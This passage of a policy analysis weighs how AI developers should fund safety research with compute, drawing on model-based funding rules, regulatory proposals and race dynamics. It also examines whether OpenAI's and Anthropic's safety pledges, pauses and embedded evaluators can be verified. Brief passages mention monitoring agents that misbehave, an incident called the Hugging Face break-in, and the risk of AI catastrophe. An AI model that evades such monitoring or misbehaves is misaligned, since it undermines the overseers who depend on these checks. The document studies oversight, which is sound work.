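| Danger removed per unit of service lost (customers = 1) | 1 | 0.74 | 1.33 |

Taking compute from customers loses less value in the 95 percent case, while taking it from capability research loses less in the 45 percent case. The losses are equal when finishing development would raise the value of customers' service by 34.3 percent. Because value grows with the square root of compute, that gain would bring customers' share of compute to 35.2 × 1.343², or 63.5 percent. If customers could use more than that after development ends, the compute for extra safety research should come from them. Otherwise, it should come from capability research.

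At this budget, spending early matters more than choosing the right source of compute. If customers could use only 45 percent of the compute, the best constant split would take all of the extra safety compute from research and leave a 55 percent chance of catastrophe, about three points lower than if it came from customers. With a finely timed schedule, the difference shrinks to less than one point. A board that cannot predict customers' future demand can therefore still get most of the benefit by doing safety work earlier.

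Where the compute comes from matters more for larger budgets. Each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. So once the regulator lets customers lose about 30 percent of their services, taking compute from capability research does less harm, even if customers could later use 95 percent of the compute.

### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

The answer also depends on how much compute the lab already gives to capability research. A percentage point of the lab's compute is a smaller share of a large research programme, so taking it causes less delay. Gan finds that research should give up the compute when it has more than 64 percent of the total, regardless of how much customers could use. When research has less than 42 percent, customers should give up the compute, even if they could never use more than they do now.

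According to Anthropic's filing, serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 62 percent in 2025 and 73 percent in the first half of 2026 therefore went to other uses. Because 73 percent is above the 64 percent threshold, Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research, especially as its customers already want more compute than it can supply.

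That conclusion is uncertain because the 73 percent also includes free users, Anthropic's own use of its models and safety research. Excluding free users leaves at least 66 percent, based on the split given earlier. Anthropic roughly estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week in 2026, and excluding that too leaves about 62 percent. Capability research could therefore have been above or below the threshold, as Gan acknowledges. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, so its answer would depend on how much compute its customers could use later.

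### Testing the assumptions

The funding rule does not depend on the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which many people would reject. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, spending early cuts it to about 14 percent, and if it is 5 percent, to 2.6 percent. The break-even point stays at 63.5 percent, because scaling all the danger up or down does not change whether taking compute from customers or from capability research reduces it more. Managers who disagree about the risk can therefore still agree on which should give up the compute, although they may disagree about whether the safety research is worth it.

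Assumptions about how well safety research works have a much larger effect. Gan relied on the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and treated that as the effect of a 12-month pause. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as this implies, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 98 percent, and nearly tripling the safety share reduces it only to 97 percent. Gan's main results also assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If it continues, the same spending leaves the chance above 99 percent. Nobody has data to settle either point, and the effectiveness number in the Gordon-Loeb model can't be measured either.

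The square-root rule for customers is also an assumption. If the value of extra service falls off faster than the rule implies, research should give up the compute in every case, and if it falls off more slowly, customers often should. Gan notes that short-run estimates of how customers respond to token prices imply that it falls off very fast. This strengthens the case for slowing research, although customers may respond differently over several years.

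### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

A regulator imposing shares like Gan's would have to know what each chip was doing. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very hard, because most research will probably contribute to both safety and capability, and the company will know much more about its research than the regulator.

Its proposal would require leading US developers to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Compared with Gan's starting split, customers would gain 25 percentage points and safety research 20, all taken from capability research.

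Developers would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used this compute for capability research would pay for all the work but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of the published experiments, making the research less relevant to their most advanced models. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capability, and raising it once the rules work.

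By a rough estimate from Gan's formulas, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to about 33 and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 12 percent. If the safety research advanced capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the period would last about 28 months and the chance would be about 19 percent. The same group supplied the risk estimates behind these figures, so they are not independent support for the proposal.

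The group would prefer a legal limit on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors. It objects to constant shares because they provide most of their extra time early, when models are still fairly weak. It wants the extra time later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. Gan's results favour early spending, and the disagreement is mainly about how quickly better models would improve safety research. In the main calculation, Gan assumes they would not improve it at all. Safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the takeoff period to justify moving it later relative to customer service.

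Fixing the compute shares in advance also does more harm when safety research overlaps with capability research. Without overlap, Gan's regulator loses at most 0.15 points by not knowing how well safety research works. The loss can reach 5.9 points if each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. This is because the safety work shortens the delay, so customers lose less and the regulator could have allocated more compute to it.

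### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and to set thresholds for them in advance. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. The think tank says current automation does not yet justify this step, but it wants a federal AI testing centre to prepare guidelines now, including plans for keeping the companies commercially viable.

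This approach has option value, because society keeps the benefits of faster research if the danger never appears. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the short version of the proposal, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not sure slowing AI development would do more good than harm, particularly if governments regulate badly.

The weak point is the time it takes to recognise that a developer has crossed the threshold. If the government acted as soon as AI could automate AI engineering, it would start at the same point as Gan's regulator, but if it took a year to agree that this had happened, it would miss the whole period of extra safety work in Gan's best two-stage plan. The AI Futures Project similarly objects to waiting because even more dangerous systems might exist before everyone agreed that the milestone had passed. A threshold based on a test that developers run every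 few weeks would be safer than one that needs a long inquiry.

### Does slowing down hand the lead to less careful rivals?

The usual objection to taking compute from capability research is that competitors will not do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers who delay a release to test more risk losing market share to less cautious companies. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, partly so that none has to sacrifice its commercial position, and says some forms of coordination would need government support. Anthropic's training delay, covered in the next section, is a case where capability research gave way.

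Gan's single-lab model represents rivals only through the 12-month deadline. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces the deadline with three equal labs competing for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three, but each lab takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

A lab in this race accepts another month's delay only if the month lowers total danger by about 8.3 points, on a scale where 100 points of danger means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. The 8.3 points are the sum of three parts:

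- 0.25 points because a later payoff is worth less.
- 0.5 points because two thirds of the danger falls on the other labs.
- 7.5 points because a lab that slows down is less likely to win the prize.

Someone setting one pace for all three labs would accept the delay for 0.25 points. Competition for the prize therefore explains most of the race in this model. But Gan set the strength of that competition to make the labs put 50 percent of their compute into research, so the result cannot show how strong competition is in reality.

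If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three almost stop, it falls to 6 percent, so one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would. But the lab that holds back is less likely to win the prize. If it finished a year behind two level rivals, its chance of winning would fall from 33 percent to about 17 percent.

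A minimum safety share alone would not stop the race. In Gan's model, when every lab must give 25 percent of its compute to safety, the labs put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, leave none for customers, and still face a 54 percent chance of catastrophe. Real companies would not abandon their customers, because they need the revenue, which the model leaves out. The result is still a good reason to pair a safety minimum with a customer minimum, as the AI Futures Project does, since a developer could otherwise meet the safety rule by taking compute from customers.

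Competitors might also slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that care only about profit and can watch each other's progress, where a disaster caused by either would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, holding back remains an equilibrium but racing at full speed does not. The argument about rivals is therefore strongest when companies believe the danger is small.

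Competition with China is harder to manage because American law cannot bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers currently learn a great deal from American models. On that estimate, the United States could slow down for up to a year and then speed up again. The 10 to 15 months of delay that Gan's formulas imply for the proposed minimum shares would use up most or all of that year. The AI Futures Project adds that racing does not necessarily protect the lead, since China might steal the most advanced American models soon after companies build them.

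Any form of restraint is harder when developers can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can keep a new capability private before releasing it, the further ahead it can get before its rival responds, and the more tempted it is to break an understanding to go slowly. A developer that gives up capability research therefore has good reason to ask for proof that its competitors are doing the same.

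## Checking whether safety commitments are kept

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's safety spending comes from the developer itself, often as a single percentage. Six questions help to show what such a promise is worth:

- What is the percentage a share of? Ten percent of research compute may be only half as much as ten percent of all compute.
- From what date does the developer count? A share of the chips it has today stays the same size while the company grows.
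- Over what period must it deliver? Without yearly amounts, a developer can leave most of the spending until the final year.
- What counts as safety? Some developers might include ordinary security.
- Who decides? If a safety team has to apply for compute, an executive with other priorities can refuse it.
- Who can check? Often only the developer has the records.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", its word for keeping control of AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI wanted to solve the problem within four years, and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to it.

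OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date", which was a fixed quantity. It did not publish that quantity, but if the compute secured by July 2023 was worth $4 billion, the pledge was worth $800 million, or $200 million a year if spread evenly over four years. That is 0.4 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Anyone who took the pledge to mean 20 percent of OpenAI's compute every year would have expected about $10 billion in 2026, 50 times as much.

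OpenAI set no yearly amounts either. Read literally, the pledge allowed it to give the team very little for three years and the rest in the fourth, so nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Days later Fortune (2024) reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge and had declined the team's requests for compute. According to Fortune, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune. The team had published research in December 2023 on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but a source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

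Leike supported much of this account under his own name. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI published no figures to contradict him. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

That summer five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Altman then wrote that the company was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and OpenAI told the senators it had never meant the promise for one team. In 2023 it had said that it expected many teams to contribute, but it had promised the compute for controlling superintelligent systems, a much narrower purpose than safety in general. Altman's version also left out "to date", so it could amount to far more compute than the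 original. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show whether it has kept either version.

Executives still decide who gets compute at OpenAI. Researchers have to apply to them for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this description and said that long-term, foundational research accounted for most of the company's compute and investment. But all research together took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so Chen must have been counting nearly all of it as long-term, or using a different total.

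In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading safety staff around a company can put them closer to the people who build the models, but it makes any one manager less likely to notice that promised compute has not arrived and resign over it, as Leike did.

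### Promises that change after the developer makes them

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has reworded a promise. In 2023 it sorted its precautions into AI Safety Levels and promised to define Level 4 by the time its models reached Level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that the company's policy at the time did not define Level 4 as promised.

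Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. It later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for Level 4. But the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was nearing a threshold, and the current policy had no detailed version of these. Anthropic's page of past versions did not flag the change, though a marked-up document linked there discussed it.

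The new arrangement may well have been better, but a customer who relied on the 2023 promise would have had to compare two long documents to learn that it was gone. Anthropic was more open in February 2026, when it announced that it was dropping its promise to hold back regardless of what competitors did.

Promises about procedure are easier to check. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first policy also committed Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and a journalist could check with one email whether it had. The promise to pause without adequate safeguards was much harder to check, because well-informed people could disagree for months about whether a safeguard was adequate.

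### OpenAI's shift of 5 to 10 percent

In September 2026 Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He was defending the company's record after the Hugging Face break-in.

The denominator for 2026 is about $50 billion if he meant all of OpenAI's compute, or about $25 billion if he meant research compute, assuming research still takes half.

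| Share moved | Yearly value, as a share of all compute | Yearly value, as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The highest of the four figures is four times the lowest. All four are yearly rates, and OpenAI made the change partway through the year. If the change began on 1 September, the company would spend only a third of the yearly amount in 2026, between about $420 million and $1.7 billion.

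Chen described an increase in the share of compute used for safety, but not the resulting share. If he meant an increase of 10 percent of all compute, which is 20 percent of research compute, OpenAI would reach the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues proposed only if it had already been using at least about 13 percent of its research compute for safety. OpenAI has not published that earlier share.

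Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, so it could account for most of the shift. If OpenAI monitors work that uses a quarter of its compute, the monitors need another 5 percent of the total, which equals Chen's lower figure. If the monitored work uses half, they need 10 percent. Monitoring is worthwhile, and better monitoring might have stopped the Hugging Face break-in much sooner. But its compute use grows automatically as the company runs more agents, and it doesn't show why the agents misbehave or how to train better ones. A shift of 5 to 10 percent may therefore not bring a large new research budget.

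Taking compute away from one model doesn't necessarily slow the company down either. When the number of chips OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, about 85 percent of the chips removed went to other classes of model (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). That left only about nine of every 100 chips originally allocated to Astra-class models for anything else. The figure also shows that OpenAI's chips can be tracked, at least by class of model. With a similar figure for safety, readers could answer most of the questions about Chen's statement.

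Days before the interview, OpenAI also paused training of its latest models. A spokesperson said training would resume when the company was confident that further safeguards were in place, so OpenAI again decides when it has done enough.

### Anthropic's delay, transfers and waiting period

Anthropic announced three measures on 30 November 2026. It delayed the pre-training of its next frontier model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and said it was moving more than 100 others. It will try out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones.

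ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will delay the training by at least six weeks, and longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

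Anthropic measures the delay from its own plan. Outsiders can't tell whether training would have started in November, since large training runs start late for many reasons. They also don't know what the chips are doing in the meantime. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $4.6 billion on compute and infrastructure every six weeks. If pre-training would have used a tenth of that, the delay frees about $460 million of chip time. The company could use that time for safety research, other capability research or customers. Giving it to customers might raise revenue for a while.

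The staff who had already transferred came mainly from the teams for pre-training, inference (running finished models) and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the additional 100 or more include some senior technical leaders. At $1 million a year each, 100 people cost $100 million a year, about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in a day. The transfers matter more than their cost suggests, because experienced researchers are harder to get than chips and each transfer also takes somebody away from capability research. To judge how much they matter, an outsider would need to know how many people stayed behind and how long the others will be away.

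Some of the new work has been reported only as a count. Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This is evidence of effort, but it doesn't establish how many of the issues would have let someone steal a model.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, the model can still do security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

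A 14-day wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes them work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the new one 1.8 times as fast. During the wait they lose a sixth of the progress they could have made, or a little over two days' worth. In a 90-day wait they would lose 15 days' worth. The 14-day wait may do more good than harm, because it gives testers two weeks to find faults in a model before it influences its successor.

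Of the three measures, the wait is the easiest for an outsider with access to verify, because the company's records should show who used the new model and when. The hard part will be deciding what a piece of work was for, because an engineer who uses the new model to speed up the company's training software could be helping both safety experiments and capability runs.

Anthropic has not bound itself to any of this. Amodei describes the measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

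### Counting papers

Anyone can count published research without a developer's permission. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2 percent of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 30,000, concerned safety. This is within the 1 to 3 percent range that Bengio and colleagues gave.

A researcher can make such an estimate by reading a random sample of papers. If 20 papers out of 1,000 concern safety, the estimate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.1 percent. Software can instead sort every paper by its title and abstract, which produces a much narrower interval, but the estimate can be badly wrong.

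Suppose there are 100,000 papers, of which 2,000 really concern safety. The software recognises 80 percent of those, or 1,600, and wrongly labels 1 percent of the other 98,000, or 980. It therefore counts 2,580 papers and reports a share of 2.6 percent. The confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 2.7 percent and excludes the true answer, because it allows for chance in the choice of papers but not for the software's mistakes. A researcher who has measured the error rates by hand can correct for them:

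(0.0258 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.02

Because safety papers are so rare, small classification errors have a large effect. If the false-positive rate were 3 percent instead of 1, the software would classify 4.5 percent of papers as safety papers.

The definition of safety can matter even more. A count that includes privacy and fairness will be much larger than one limited to work on loss of control, though both are valid.

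Paper counts are least reliable for companies, which choose what to publish. A developer with 1,000 research projects, 50 of them on safety, might publish 40 of the safety projects, because they help its reputation and give little away, and only 60 of the others. Safety would then make up 40 percent of its published research but 5 percent of all its research. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for technical safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from the previous two and a half years and found 80. These papers show which problems the companies publish on, but not what share of their effort went into those problems.

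### Company accounts and pooled funds

Auditors check a company's total spending, but accounting rules don't require a separate line for AI safety, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't contain one. Anthropic estimates that roughly 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, which is more informative than anything OpenAI has published about its current share. Based on how Anthropic divided its compute between research and other uses in the first half of the year, that is about 4 percent of all its compute. If that share held for those six months, it would come to about $360 million. But a single week may not be typical, and Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety.

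A pooled fund is easier to track because it publishes its grants. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund had more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, to support independent researchers. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The Forum took over when the institute closed in 2025, so the companies' own association now manages a fund meant to support independent work. A later round gave about $5 million to 11 projects in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents.

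These grants probably helped the people who received them, since $500,000 is a large sum for a university laboratory. But they are weak evidence of the companies' priorities, because OpenAI alone expected to spend $10 million on compute every 1.75 hours in 2026.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Papers and grants don't show how a developer divides its chips. People inside the company can find out, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave six of METR's staff access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

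METR has done something similar to measuring a budget. ABC News reported that, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Evaluators could estimate the safety share by drawing 400 chip-hours at random from a quarter's records, finding out what each one was used for, and classifying it as safety, capability or both. If 24 of the 400 were for safety, the share would be 6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 9 percent. That is precise enough to confirm a shift of ten percentage points. Two evaluators should classify each hour separately, because their rate of disagreement shows how vague the definition of safety work is. Sampling from the whole quarter also stops a company from inflating its share by running its safety experiments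 in the week of the check.

Some things would remain hard to see even with full access to the records:

- Compute that the safety team wanted but did not request because it expected a refusal.
- What executives intend to do next quarter.
- What the developer would have spent without the pledge.
- Whether a project that is useful for both safety and capability would have gone ahead anyway.

Redactions could also be a problem. A developer has a fair commercial reason to hide its total compute, but it could let evaluators publish the share used for safety without the total, or confirm that the share stayed above an agreed minimum. METR's staff are also at Anthropic by invitation, without the legal authority a bank examiner has.

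Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that managers had objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking anything. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

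Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence behind the dismissals, but either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Korbak feared OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would carry out assessments inside the company, each within an agreed scope. They would see a budget only if their scope included it.

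Until now, staff who went to the press have done most of the checking, and people know what happened to the 20 percent pledge only because of them. According to Newsroom America, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that nobody was properly monitoring the models during training.

### Do pledges serve marketing or regulation?

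Sceptics doubt that developers make these promises for the sake of safety. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win rules that would favour it over smaller companies. Others think developers make promises to avoid rules. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes six companies promising to "self-police" AI development in a document that President Trump drew up after talks at the White House.

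Podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, accepts that OpenAI's training pause was expensive and admirable, but expects competition to weaken voluntary restraint even if the executives mean what they say. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years before he resigned, blames the company's culture. He thinks OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear.

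Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's evidence that good practices spread through recruitment. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so the companies they turn down may be misled about what matters to recruits. He also considers the standard Anthropic is racing towards badly inadequate. He is more generous about the company's record, saying it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

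Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them, and that the California safety law it supported exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. His November 2026 essay is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic makes promises to keep regulators away. In it he says voluntary commitments are not enough, asks for regulators who can block the training of a model, and opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further. He also wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for that, though a rich company can still bear the cost of new rules more easily than a poor one.

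Chen answered that OpenAI would not fall far behind the frontier, because it wants to set an industry norm and cares deeply about alignment. OpenAI has also published more about itself than it had to. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI called transparency about risks, incidents and safeguards necessary "but not sufficient", and said that people need to understand how AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies.

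A developer's motives for making a safety commitment matter less if outsiders can verify that it is kept. A pledge that Anthropic made purely for publicity would still be effective if METR could confirm that Anthropic kept it. The share price does not show whether a pledge was sincere. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the six-week delay, and although other news may have been responsible, investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

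Developers have a legal reason to be vague about safety. California is suing OpenAI partly over allegedly misleading statements about safety, and a company's lawyers will find it much easier to defend "we take safety seriously" than "we spent 12 percent of our research compute on safety last quarter". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than case-by-case decisions by each company to slow down. Developers are unlikely to volunteer precise figures while their rivals publish none. A rule requiring all of them to report the share of research compute they spend on safety, using the same definition, would remove the advantage of staying vague.
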